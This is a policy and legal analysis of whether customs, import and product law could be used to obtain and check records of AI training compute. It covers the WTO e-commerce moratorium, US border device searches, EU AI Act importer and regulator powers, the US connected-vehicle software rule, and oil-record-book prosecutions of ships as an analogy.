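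For almost three decades, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement also kept customs duties off electronic transmissions. Members adopted this moratorium in 1998 and renewed it roughly every two years. According to Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026), it covers cross-border software downloads, e-books, streaming and video games. Murray, in *US pushes for permanent ban on ecommerce tariffs despite opposition*, calls the original wording "vague by design" and says that people also take it to include data transfers and video calls. On that reading, it would cover downloads of model weights and a chatbot's answers.

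The latest extension was due to end in March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. The United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent, while India and some other developing countries objected to losing tariff revenue. A UN research paper estimated their potential loss at $10 billion for 2017, but a study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that value-added or sales taxes on digital services could largely offset it. The members did not agree on an extension. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described the moratorium as "currently lapsed" after members also failed to settle the matter at a later meeting.

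Sixty-six WTO members adopted their own agreement, which bars duties on electronic transmissions between their people and companies. They may review that article after five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *A Group of WTO Members Adopt E-Com Agreement, Extension of Moratorium*. By July the group had 67 members, and the United States and Brazil had joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status in the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

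The moratorium covered only duties, so it never stopped a state from requiring records of a model's training. Its end could still lead to such requirements, because a government that wants to tax downloads has to learn who received what and how much it was worth. That requires some kind of import declaration, and the government could add a line to it for training compute.

In 2018, Indonesia created tariff lines for software and other digital products sent electronically, at a rate of zero, and it later required import declarations for them. In a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, it committed to eliminating the tariff lines and suspending the declaration requirement. If the United States began requiring customs declarations for downloaded models, it would be imposing a requirement similar to the one it had pressed Indonesia to drop.

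### Drives from Beijing to Malaysia

Customs law applies to a physical drive in a way that it does not apply to a download. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Sending the data online would have taken a long time and might have attracted attention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid alarming Malaysian customs.

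Each engineer carried 15 drives. Tom's Hardware reports that each drive held 80 terabytes, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, but MSPoweruser's *Chinese AI Firms Fly Hard Drives, Tap Foreign Nvidia Servers* gives 80 terabytes as the total. The smaller total seems more likely, because the largest hard drives then on sale held less than 40 terabytes. MSPoweruser also reports that the engineers trained the model in Malaysia and took its parameters home.

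A Malaysian officer might have learned something about the planned run from the incoming drives. If the 80 terabytes were all plain text, they would hold 20 trillion tokens at about four bytes per token. This figure is only a rough guide to D in the formula 6 · P · D, because a training program can read the same data several times or skip much of it, and images take up far more space than text.

A Chinese officer would have learned less from the outgoing drives, since the size of a model file does not depend on the amount of training data. The scheduler entries, chip readings and bill would normally have stayed with the data centre in Malaysia.

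Those records would be useful. Servers of this type usually hold eight chips, so 300 servers would hold about 2,400. If these were H100s, running them for 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips would also have an aggregate TPP of about 38 million, more than three times the trigger in the new US remote-access rule. Both governments would be interested in the run, but neither could get these figures from the drives alone.

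### Searches at the American border

If the Brazilian engineer with the large model arrived in the United States, border officers could search the engineer's belongings without a warrant. CBP applies this power to phones, laptops and drives. A CBP directive from January 2018 distinguishes basic from advanced searches. In a basic search, an officer looks through the device by hand and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment to review, copy or analyse the contents. This requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation of a law that CBP enforces or a national-security concern.

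The distinction between basic and advanced searches is hard to apply to a bare drive, because it has no screen. An officer who plugs the drive into a government computer to read the files seems to be conducting an advanced search, even if looking at the file names takes only two minutes. If the engineer opened the drive on a personal laptop instead, the officer could probably treat the inspection as a basic search.

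Under the directive, officers may examine only what is stored on the device, and they must disconnect it from the network, or ask the traveller to do so, before searching it. Even if the engineer's laptop has a working login to the cluster in São Paulo, the officer may not use it to open the complete scheduler log. This restriction keeps officers from seeing the most useful evidence, but it is easy to defend because the border power covers only things that cross the border, and the log has not.

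Encryption can also obstruct a search. If CBP can't open a drive, it can keep it, normally for up to five days, while it tries to get in. It can refuse entry to most foreign visitors, which puts pressure on a foreign engineer to give up the password, but it has to admit American citizens. CBP searches few devices. In fiscal year 2024, it carried out about 47,000 searches, roughly nine in ten of them basic, while more than 400 million travellers arrived.

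The federal appeals courts have generally not required a warrant to search a drive at the border. But they disagree about how much suspicion the Constitution requires for an advanced search and what it allows officers to look for, so the engineer's rights could depend on the airport where the search takes place.

| Appeals court | Some of its airports | Suspicion needed for an advanced search | What officers may look for |
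| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Circuit, *Alasaad* (2021) | Boston | CBP's own standard is enough | Contraband, and evidence of violations of laws that CBP enforces |
| Fourth Circuit, *Kolsuz* (2018) and *Aigbekaen* (2019) | Washington Dulles | Suspicion of the particular traveller | Evidence of offences connected to the border, such as illegal exports |
| Ninth Circuit, *Cotterman* (2013) and *Cano* (2019) | Los Angeles, San Francisco, Seattle | Reasonable suspicion that the device contains contraband | Digital contraband only |
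| Eleventh Circuit, *Touset* (2018) | Miami, Atlanta | None under the Constitution, though CBP's directive still applies | Contraband at least, which was the subject of the case |

In *Cotterman*, the Ninth Circuit required reasonable suspicion for detailed forensic examinations, because a laptop can hold years of private life. In *Cano*, it went further and ruled that the border search power exists to keep out contraband, so officers need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Digital contraband means files that are illegal in themselves, such as images of child sexual abuse. In *Alasaad*, the First Circuit found the *Cano* rule too narrow, because evidence can also help officers stop illegal imports. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Alasaad* in 2021.

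A compute log is evidence about training, not contraband. In Los Angeles, an officer could not search the engineer's drive for a compute log without a warrant. In Boston, an officer could search for one only as evidence of a violation of a law that CBP enforces, and no such law currently concerns training compute. Officers might have a better reason to search if they suspected that the engineer had broken export controls. *Kolsuz* involved a man trying to take gun parts out of the country without a licence. Officers conducting an export-control search might come across training records, but they would be investigating the movement of controlled goods.

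### What the drive would show

An officer who gained access to the drive would probably find only the finished weights, about two terabytes, which show the parameter count but not the training compute. The file dates would show when someone saved or copied the files, which may not be when the model was trained.

The officer would learn more from a full training copy, which is used to restart a run. Besides the weights, it usually contains the running averages used to calculate the next adjustments to them, and often a count of the steps so far. It is several times larger than the finished model. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, the Brazilian model's training copy would be about 14 terabytes, so its size alone would suggest that the drive held more than a product for delivery.

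If the copy recorded the number of steps and a settings file next to it gave the tokens per step, the officer could calculate the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. That figure would omit the reinforcement learning that took the model past 10^26 FLOP, unless the drive also held records of the later stage. The officer would also have no independent figure to compare with the calculation, because the chip readings and bills would still be in Brazil. An engineer delivering a model has no reason to carry a training copy, and one with something to hide would not bring it.

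### What Congress would have to enact

Congress would first have to make a compute record a condition for admitting certain goods. It could, for instance, bar imports of products containing a model trained with more than a set number of FLOP unless the importer has the required record. Under section 1509, the record would then be an entry record, and CBP's existing 30-day deadline and penalties would apply. Congress could leave the details to an agency, since entry records include those required by regulation as well as by statute.

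The threshold would need a rule for small models that learn from large ones. The robots' model might have taken only 10^23 FLOP to train, while its teacher took 1.2 × 10^26. If Congress left out the teacher's compute, as the European Commission does, the robots would enter without a record. If Congress counted it, the distributor would have to get compute figures for a model it never received.

It would also have to decide what the record should contain. A one-page statement of total training compute would be easy for the distributor to file, but CBP would have almost no way to check it. A full log would be more useful, but it would expose the developer's trade secrets to a distributor in Miami that could not interpret it. It seems better to require the statement at entry and make the developer keep the supporting log. The developer could send the log directly to an agency with the necessary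 expertise, and CBP would only have to check that the agency had accepted the statement.

The existing record-keeping duty would not achieve this on its own, because it covers only the records a business normally keeps. Congress would have to specify which scheduler entries, chip readings and bills the developer must preserve, and for how long. It could also require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States and agree to produce the log. If the developer refused, CBP could stop its robots at the port, which state attorneys general cannot do under the AI laws in California and New York.

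The penalties would need to change for models on drives. The U.S. Customs Service's *Valuation of CD-ROM subscription software* explains that Customs has traditionally valued imported software at the value of the disc or tape alone. If the same practice applied to the large model, Customs would value it at the price of its drive, although the 84 million GPU-hours behind it would cost $168 million at $2 an hour. On a $100 drive, the maximum penalty for wilfully withholding an entry record would be $75. The practice may not apply, because the international decision behind it excludes media that contain semiconductors, as modern drives do. Congress could avoid the question by setting a fixed penalty.

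A law on drives might also change what officers may search for. If Congress banned the import of weights without a compute record, the undeclared weights could count as digital contraband, and even the Ninth Circuit might allow an advanced search with reasonable suspicion. But officers would be looking for the weights, and would still have no right to open the log in São Paulo. Developers might challenge the ban under the First Amendment, because some federal appeals courts have treated computer code as protected speech. It is less clear that this protection extends to weights, which people can't read as they read code.

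None of these changes would cover the chatbot or a download. Congress could extend the Tariff Act to electronic transmissions, and the concurring judge in the Federal Circuit's decision mentioned a failed bill that would have given the USITC power over digital imports. But officers would still have no place to stop the transmission. It would be simpler to put the obligation on any developer that serves American customers, as California and New York do, and add a requirement to keep the log. A court could enforce that obligation against the developer's American income without deciding whether anything had been imported.

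## AI inside imported products: EU customs holds and the US connected-vehicle rule

Under EU product law, manufacturers of some products that contain AI will have to describe the computing resources they used for training, and customs officers can already hold a shipment whose required documents are missing or doubtful. No US statute makes a compute record a condition of entry for imported goods, but a narrower US rule for cars requires carmakers to be able to show who wrote certain software.

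An example shipment helps explain the EU rules. In October 2028, a distributor in Rotterdam imports 20 hospital CT scanners, a new model from a manufacturer in Osaka. Each scanner contains a small AI model that flags suspected strokes so that doctors look at those scans first.

### Products and dates

The AI Act treats the stroke detector as a high-risk AI system because it is a safety component of a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The Omnibus of July 2026 narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that only adds convenience or improves performance, such as a program that saves electricity between patients. Software whose failure would endanger someone's health still counts, including the stroke detector.

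The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products like the scanner. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same two dates.

Some scanners will be exempt from the duties even after that. According to a recital of the Omnibus, if at least one unit of a product type was lawfully on the market before the deadline, more units can be imported under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. A manufacturer with a new scanner nearly ready in the summer of 2028 therefore has a good reason to sell one in July. A significant design change ends the exemption, but the recital does not specify whether retraining the AI model counts as one.

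Before the Omnibus, the importer duties and technical file described below would have applied to any high-risk AI in the Brazilian developer's delivery robots if it had sent them to Rotterdam instead of Miami. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products, including cars, that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own safety laws. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on technical documentation, so they may again include a description of training compute.

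The Commission could also reduce the AI Act duties that apply to the scanner before they take effect. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus includes a new power for the Commission to limit the Act's documentation and importer duties where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. It could decide that medical-device files are sufficient and drop the entry on computing resources a year before any manufacturer has to write one.

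### What the importer checks

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 23*, a copy of the AI Act's article on importers, lists four things that the Rotterdam distributor must verify before it sells a scanner:

- the manufacturer has carried out the required conformity assessment;
- the manufacturer has drawn up the technical documentation;
- the scanner has its CE marking (the manufacturer's mark of compliance with EU law), a declaration of conformity and instructions for use;
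- the manufacturer has appointed an authorised representative in the EU.

The distributor must keep the declaration, the instructions and any certificate for ten years. It does not have to keep the technical documentation, but it must ensure that the authorities can get that documentation. If the distributor has sufficient reason to think that the system does not comply with the rules or that someone falsified the papers, it must not sell the scanner.

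A distributor could do all of this without reading anything about how the manufacturer trained the stroke detector, so the importer's check establishes only that a file exists. Not requiring the distributor to read about the training seems reasonable, for the same reasons that the distributor in Miami should not receive a full compute log.

### The entry on computing resources

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what the file must contain, including the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system. This covers more activities than the EU's compute count for general-purpose models, which leaves out evaluations and failed experiments. The requirement is also vaguer, because it does not require a figure in FLOP or a margin of error.

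The Osaka manufacturer might write that it trained the detector on eight H100 chips for six days. Using the hardware formula and assuming 40% utilisation, an official could estimate the training compute at about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below any threshold in the AI laws. If the manufacturer wrote only "a GPU cluster", the official could calculate nothing, but the entry would not obviously be unlawful. Springlex's *Annex IV Technical documentation referred to in Article 11(1)* reproduces the annex's wording, which asks for the contents "as applicable to the relevant AI system" and so gives the manufacturer some room to argue. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may also use a simplified form once the Commission has designed it.

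The entry is harder to write if the manufacturer started from another company's model. Six days of fine-tuning might follow months of training by a developer in California, and Annex IV does not make clear whether the resources used to train "the system" include those months. The Act requires the manufacturer and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information the manufacturer needs. This applies to the supplier of a general-purpose model even if it gives the model away under an open-source licence. But the supplier could reasonably argue that the manufacturer does not need the original compute figure to show that a scanner is safe.

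Raw training logs are not on the Annex IV list, although test logs and signed test reports are. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but this requirement concerns use after sale. For the scanner, these logs might show when it flagged a patient's scan, but they would contain nothing about the six days in Osaka.

The first outsider to read the file will usually work for a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer needs this body's certificate before it can sell the scanner in the EU. The notified body can ask for the training data and, if everything else proves insufficient, for the trained model and its parameters. It can notice if the compute entry is empty, but it has less reason to ask whether the number is right, because it assesses whether the scanner is safe and meets the Act's requirements,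 none of which limits training compute.

### Four working days at the port

Customs officers can already stop a shipment under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general product rules. Articles 25 to 28 cover goods that an importer declares for "release for free circulation", the customs procedure that lets foreign goods onto the EU market (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated text). Officers choose which shipments to examine based on risk. The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale, can tell them which manufacturers or types of product to watch.

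Officers must suspend the release of the scanners if required documents are missing, or if they reasonably doubt that the documents are authentic, accurate or complete. They must also do so if the CE marking is false or misleading, if they cannot identify the responsible company, or if they have another reason to believe the product breaks EU law. This power is stronger than any that US customs has over a compute log, because reasonable doubt about a document is enough to stop the goods.

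But it applies to the papers that must accompany the product. The scanners travel with a declaration of conformity and instructions, while the technical file stays with the manufacturer and its representative. An officer in Rotterdam could spot a declaration for the wrong model but would not see that the compute entry in the technical file was blank.

Customs must notify the regulator immediately after suspending release. The regulator has four working days to ask customs to maintain the hold. Without that request, customs releases the scanners, provided the other import formalities are complete. Four days is enough to establish that a declaration is missing, but very little time to get a technical file from Osaka, translate it and check a calculation. The regulator can ask for a longer hold first and investigate afterwards, and the articles on suspension set no maximum length. If the authorised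 representative is in Ireland and will not cooperate, the Dutch regulator can ask its Irish counterpart for help, which has up to 30 days to reply.

A hold puts pressure on the manufacturer because the 20 scanners, at €400,000 each, would be worth €8 million, and hospitals would be waiting for them. If the regulator concludes that the scanners may not be sold, customs refuses to release them and records the reason in its data system. Officials may also destroy products that endanger users. A regulator would be very unlikely to refuse or destroy a shipment over one incomplete line about computing resources. It would more likely tell the manufacturer to complete the file.

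The regulation also states that release is not proof of conformity, so the regulator can still examine the file a year after the scanners have gone to hospitals.

Article 35 of the same regulation could allow checks to take place where the records are kept. The Commission may approve a foreign country's own inspections of products just before export if audits confirm that the country has an effective system. EU officials may then rely on those inspections and check fewer goods at the port. For the scanners, a Japanese authority could read the training logs in Osaka, in Japanese, with the engineers nearby. This would suit compute records well, but the scheme covers compliance with EU product law, which does not require anyone to keep such records.

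### Data sets and source code

Article 74 of the AI Act gives the market surveillance authority deeper access than customs has. The manufacturer must give it full access, remotely if necessary, to the documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already tried to do so with the documentation and data. The Omnibus did not amend this article, and it left AI in regulated products to national authorities, even where the AI Office supervises the underlying general-purpose model.

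With this access, a regulator could check the scanner's compute figure fairly well. Suppose the data set has 2 million scans and the source code shows that training went through them 50 times, for 100 million passes in total. If the model uses 5.5 trillion operations per scan in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass, training took 100 million × 1.65 × 10^13, or about 1.65 × 10^21 FLOP. That matches eight chips running for six days at 40% utilisation. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not mention training data in this way, and a language model's data set would be enormous.

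A data set kept for the regulator may not be the one the manufacturer used, the code on file may come from a later version, and neither would show the runs the manufacturer abandoned. Only the scheduler entries and chip readings could settle those questions, and Article 74 does not name them. The regulator could try using its general power under Regulation 2019/1020 to demand data on a product's technical aspects, wherever the company stores that data. This power would probably cover training logs if the regulator could explain why they matter to the scanner's safety.

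That explanation is the weak point, because the stroke detector is high-risk due to its use in a hospital and would be just as high-risk if it had been trained with a thousandth of the compute. A wrong compute figure might show that the manufacturer keeps careless records, but it would not change which duties apply. For general-purpose models, however, the figure can determine whether the strictest duties apply.

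### Chinese and Russian software in American cars

The US rule on connected vehicles concerns the origin of a car's technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) introduced it in January 2025 on national-security grounds, out of concern that a company under Chinese or Russian control could collect data from cars on American roads or operate them remotely. The government's online edition of the regulations, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), showed the rule in force as Subpart D of Part 791 on 17 July 2026.

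The rule covers road vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that communicate wirelessly with other devices or networks. It restricts their automated driving systems and connectivity systems. An automated driving system can do all of the driving for a sustained period, so the rule does not cover ordinary lane-keeping assistance. Connectivity systems include mobile-network modems and the software that runs them.

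| Restricted activity | Companies concerned | Starts with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importing cars, or selling new ones, that contain driving or connectivity software from a supplier linked to China or Russia | Any company that makes or imports connected cars for the US market | Model year 2027 |
| Selling new cars with such software or with connectivity hardware, whoever made it | Carmakers that are themselves linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
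| Importing connectivity hardware from a supplier linked to China or Russia | Hardware importers | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year |

A supplier is "linked" if, for instance, it has its headquarters in China, or a Chinese company or the Chinese government controls it through shares, board seats or contracts. Employing Chinese citizens does not alone make a supplier linked. The bureau can authorise barred transactions case by case and may require audits as a condition.

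The rule's wording fits conventional programs better than AI models. It covers "software-based components" run by the car's main processors, and a driving model's weights presumably count as part of one. But it exempts open-source software whose human-readable source code is available in full, and weights are not source code. If an American carmaker built its driving system on a freely downloadable Chinese model, it could not be sure that the exemption applied. Its claim to the exemption would be weaker still if it modified the model for its own use and kept the result private, because the exemption excludes modified software that a company does not share.

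### Evidence of who wrote the software

A carmaker must file a declaration of conformity with the bureau at least 60 days before it first imports or sells cars from a new model year that contain covered software. If nothing material has changed since the previous year, it can confirm that year's declaration instead. The declaration identifies the cars and certifies that no supplier linked to China or Russia designed, developed, made or supplied the software. An authorised signatory must sign it, and a knowingly false statement is a crime.

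The carmaker must also certify that it, or someone on its behalf, holds evidence of at least the author's name, a timestamp, the component and the supplier for every proprietary addition to the software. This record is much more specific than the EU's entry on computing resources. It resembles the change history that programmers already keep, which lists a name and date for each edit.

For an AI model, though, that history can omit another model whose outputs were used in training. Suppose a company in Munich sells driving software to a carmaker in Detroit. The change history would name the engineers who wrote the training program, but it would not show that the model learned to drive partly by copying the outputs of a larger Chinese model. It also would not show the compute that either model used. The rule does not specify whether training on another model's outputs makes that model's developer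 a supplier.

Suppliers may not want a customer to see their records, so the rule lets them send confidential documents straight to the bureau. The carmaker only has to certify that it has taken all possible measures, by contract or otherwise, to ensure that suppliers will send those documents. According to the bureau's published guidance, a carmaker can declare conformity on this basis without hiring an outside assessor. The same arrangement would suit training-compute logs.

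Carmakers and hardware importers must keep their main business records on each transaction, including contracts, import papers, invoices and outside assessors' reports, for at least ten years, twice as long as ordinary US import records. The rule does not name the software's change history, so a carmaker could question whether the ten years apply to it, but deleting it would be unwise because it is evidence for a signed declaration. The bureau can demand complete information under oath, take testimony and subpoena documents. Most of the people it deals with are in the United States, because the rule defines carmakers and hardware importers as US persons. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

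No officer inspects the software at the port. The bureau may verify a declaration, and it does so through documents. The rule concerns imports and sales of new cars, so it does not clearly cover an update that an owner downloads later. A software update alone also does not oblige the carmaker to file a revised declaration.

### The legal authority behind the car rule

The connected-vehicle rule rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes trade regulations. IEEPA lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency. Under that law, a 2019 executive order let the Commerce Department block technology transactions with companies controlled by "foreign adversaries". Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 791* lists both the connected-vehicle rule and a separate set of procedures for reviewing individual transactions.

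This authority is broader than the car rule. The order covers acquiring, installing and using technology as well as importing it, and it also covers services. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the review procedures to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and, a few months later, from sending updates to existing customers. Most of that software arrived by download. The order's wording could support a similar measure against a Chinese chatbot, or a rule requiring a declaration about how a Chinese developer trained its model.

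The authority depends on a link to a foreign adversary, so it could not be used against the Brazilian developer or the manufacturer in Osaka. IEEPA also prevents the president from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and a developer could argue that its chatbot's answers qualify too.

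The June 2026 order against Anthropic does not settle how far IEEPA extends because, according to the National Law Review, it relied on export-control law.

### From a file's existence to its truth

| Check | Who carries it out | What it can establish | What remains unknown about training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importer's check under Article 23 | The distributor in Rotterdam | The technical file exists | Everything in the file |
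| Customs hold | Customs officers | The accompanying papers are present and look genuine | Everything in the technical file |
| Assessment before sale | The notified body | The file is complete enough for a certificate | Whether the compute entry is accurate |
| Access under Article 74 | The national regulator | Roughly how much compute the final run needed | Abandoned runs, and whether the data and code are the ones used |
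| US declaration of conformity | The carmaker, which certifies it | A named person vouches for the software's origin | Training compute, data and any teacher model |
| Demand for supporting evidence | The US Bureau of Industry and Security | Who wrote each addition, and when | The same |

The EU checks can get closer to training compute, but the US rule makes a carmaker say who holds the evidence before the first car arrives, so the bureau knows where to ask. The EU checks have no such requirement, so a customs officer with doubts about a scanner has to call the regulator, which then has to find the file.

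Neither system can stop a model that a foreign company offers only online. EU customs can suspend release only after someone declares goods, and a hospital that sends its scans to a server in Osaka has no goods to declare. The connected-vehicle rule defines an import as the entry of an "article" into US customs territory, and its other bans depend on the sale of a new car or a service that uses one.

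The rest of the EU's rules would still apply to an online stroke detector. If a reseller in Utrecht marketed it under the Japanese company's name, the reseller would count as an importer under the AI Act, even though nothing had passed through a port. If the hospital bought it directly from the manufacturer in Osaka, there would be no importer, and the regulator would have to deal with the manufacturer or its authorised representative. The regulator could demand the same documents and data as for the scanner, but it would have no shipment to hold while it waited for them.

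## Ships' oil record books: inspecting a foreign log in port

A foreign merchant ship has to carry an oil record book, in which the crew writes down what it does with the ship's oil and oily waste. Officials can inspect the book in every port the ship visits. Much of the work it records happens on the high seas, so an inspector in Texas has to check a record of events that no official saw. An authority asking about a training run in São Paulo has much the same problem. American courts have also ruled on whether the United States can punish someone for a false log of events outside its waters.

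MARPOL, the 1973/1978 international convention on pollution from ships, requires the oil record book. A ship's engine room produces two main kinds of oily waste. Bilge water collects at the bottom of the ship and mixes with leaked oil. Sludge is left over when the crew cleans heavy fuel before burning it. The crew may pump bilge water overboard only after a separator has cut its oil content to 15 parts per million, and it must burn the sludge or pay a port to take it. A dishonest crew can save time and money by pumping the waste straight into the sea.

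### What the crew writes down

The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Oil Record Book Part I* (2023) is a blank record book for oil tankers of at least 150 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) and other ships of at least 400. Tankers also keep a second part for their cargo.

The book uses a letter for each type of operation and a number for each detail. When the crew discharges bilge water manually, the engineer enters the code D, the quantity, the start and stop times and the method. If the water went through the separator, the engineer adds the ship's position at the start and end. The crew also records the amount in each sludge tank every week, all fuel taken on, and any failure of the filtering equipment, with the time and reason. The officer in charge signs for each operation, and the captain signs each completed page. The US version of the rule, eCFR's *Oil Record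 Book*, requires the crew to make the entries "without delay".

The book stays on board, and the ship must keep it for three years after the last entry. Ships that hold the international oil-pollution certificate must make their entries in English, French or Spanish, even if they also use another language. According to the printed instructions, tank gauges, temperature and oil clinging to the tank walls limit the accuracy of the recorded quantities. The instructions also say the master should get a receipt whenever a port takes waste from the ship, which gives the inspector a document the crew didn't write. A ship can keep an electronic book instead, but the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) requires approval from a recognised organisation, one of the private bodies that certify ships for governments.

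Officials of any MARPOL country may inspect a ship's oil record book while the ship is in port and copy any entry. They can require the master to certify the copy, and courts must then admit it as evidence of the facts in the entry. The officials must work quickly and avoid delaying the ship unduly. None of the AI laws gives an authority such a simple way to get a foreign company's log admitted as evidence.

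### An inspection in port

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, publishes procedures for these inspections, the latest of which took effect on 1 January 2026. The procedures are not binding, but regional groups of port authorities widely follow them, as the shipping site MaritimeCyprus' *IMO* (2026) explains. The groups coordinate their visits so that several countries do not inspect the same ship one after another. They also apply MARPOL's standards to ships from countries that have not joined the treaty, so an owner gains little by registering a ship there. In Britain, a high-risk ship is due for an expanded inspection six months after its last inspection in the region, according to the official notice *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026).

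An inspector normally starts with the certificates. The oil-pollution certificate describes the ship's tanks and filtering equipment. If it is valid, then under MARPOL the inspector checks the equipment no further unless there are "clear grounds" to do so. The inspector doesn't need clear grounds to open the oil record book, but contradictory entries in it can provide them. So can missing papers, a complaint from the crew, or an engineer who can't operate the separator.

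Suppose a bulk carrier arrives in Houston after an 18-day voyage from Santos, Brazil, having burned 30 tonnes of heavy fuel a day. As a rule of thumb, cleaning such fuel leaves about 1.5% of it as sludge, so 540 tonnes of fuel should have produced roughly 8 tonnes. The oil record book shows that the sludge tank gained only 1 tonne and that no sludge was burned or delivered to a port. The inspector can measure the depth of liquid in the tank (a "sounding") and convert it to a volume using the ship's own tables. If the tank holds what the book shows, about 7 tonnes of sludge are missing, and the inspector can ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as unusually clean fuel.

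The inspector can also ask an engineer to run the separator, open the discharge pipe to look for oil, and check for fresh paint where someone may have recently removed a connection. The separator's oil meter keeps its own electronic record, which the inspector can compare with the discharges recorded in the book. The inspector can interview crew members separately.

The IMO's 2023 list of possible reasons to detain a ship includes a missing oil record book, a broken separator and an unauthorised bypass pipe. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets the Coast Guard hold a ship that breaks the pollution rules or does not match its certificate until it can sail without presenting an unreasonable threat to the marine environment. Repairs may end the detention even if the book was false. But if there is reasonable cause to think the owner or operator may owe a fine, the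 Coast Guard can also have customs withhold the clearance the ship needs to leave. Customs may grant clearance once someone posts a bond, so the government can secure its money before any trial. Under MARPOL, a country that unduly detains a ship must compensate the owner.

### The *Pacific Ruby* and the duty to maintain the book

US pollution rules require a ship to "maintain" an oil record book, but they apply to foreign ships only in American waters. If an engineer on a foreign ship makes a false entry in mid-ocean, prosecutors therefore have to show that an offence took place in American waters. A knowing violation is a crime, and an unknowing one can bring a civil penalty.

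*United States v. Jho* (2008) concerned the *Pacific Ruby*, a Marshall Islands-flagged ship that carried petroleum from offshore tankers to ports on the Gulf of Mexico. An engineer on board told the Coast Guard about unlawful discharges and said the chief engineer, Kun Yun Jho, had tampered with the pollution-detection equipment. The Coast Guard boarded the ship at Port Neches, Texas, and discussed its oil record book with Jho and the captain, but found the ship apparently in compliance. Although inspectors had the tip and access to the ship, the log and the chief engineer during that visit, they found evidence supporting the tip only at a later port stop.

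Prosecutors charged Jho and the ship's owner, Overseas Shipholding Group, with eight record-book offences, one for each time the ship entered an American port with a book they allegedly knew to be inaccurate. The trial court dismissed these charges as contrary to international law, but the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reinstated them.

The defendants argued that "maintain" meant only making the required entries, so any offence had happened outside American waters, where the crew had made or omitted them. Judge Garza, who wrote the court's opinion, replied that a crew could then avoid the rules altogether by falsifying the whole book just before reaching American waters. He read "maintain" as a duty to have a book that is accurate, "or at least not knowingly inaccurate", when the ship enters those waters. The offence was therefore bringing a false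 book into port, wherever the crew had written it.

They also relied on the principle that a ship is subject to the law of its flag. Garza accepted the principle but found that it applies mainly on the high seas, where no other country has territorial authority. A merchant ship that enters a foreign port to trade also becomes subject to local law, and the flag country and the port country can both have jurisdiction at once.

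The trial court had also relied on two articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not ratified. One concerns dumping waste, and the other generally limits penalties to fines when foreign ships pollute a country's territorial sea. Garza found that, even if the articles applied, neither limited what a country may do about offences in its ports. Another article lets port states bring cases over some discharges on the high seas.

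The decision only allowed the charges to go ahead. The court also did not decide whether eight port calls with the same false book could count as eight offences, because the trial court had not considered that question.

### The *Kriton* and its hose

A year later, the Second Circuit's *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009) reached the same result after a jury trial. Ionia, a Liberian company headquartered in Greece, managed the Bahamian-flagged tanker *Kriton*. On the orders of senior engineers, the crew pumped oily waste into the sea through what it called a "magic hose", which bypassed the separator. The crew made false entries to conceal this, hid the hose during a Coast Guard inspection in March 2007, and lied to the officers. The jury convicted Ionia on all 18 counts.

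The crew had made no false entries in American waters, and Ionia argued that "maintaining" a book only meant keeping it in the ship's possession. The court disagreed, citing a dictionary that defines the word partly as keeping something in a state of "repair, efficiency, or validity". It also pointed to MARPOL's enforcement system, in which a port state that suspects a violation reports it to the country whose flag the ship flies. Port states would have little to report if foreign ships could arrive with false books.

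The court upheld a fine of $4.9 million. Ionia had been convicted of a similar crime in 2004 and was on probation when the *Kriton*'s crew falsified the book. The Department of Justice reported that at least 968 tons of waste were unaccounted for in the ship's record books, so the false log contained evidence of the unrecorded discharges. Business groups supporting Ionia argued that prosecutors should have to prove that a company had no effective policies against such crimes. The court refused, because a compliance programme does not excuse a company when its employees break the law within the scope of their work.

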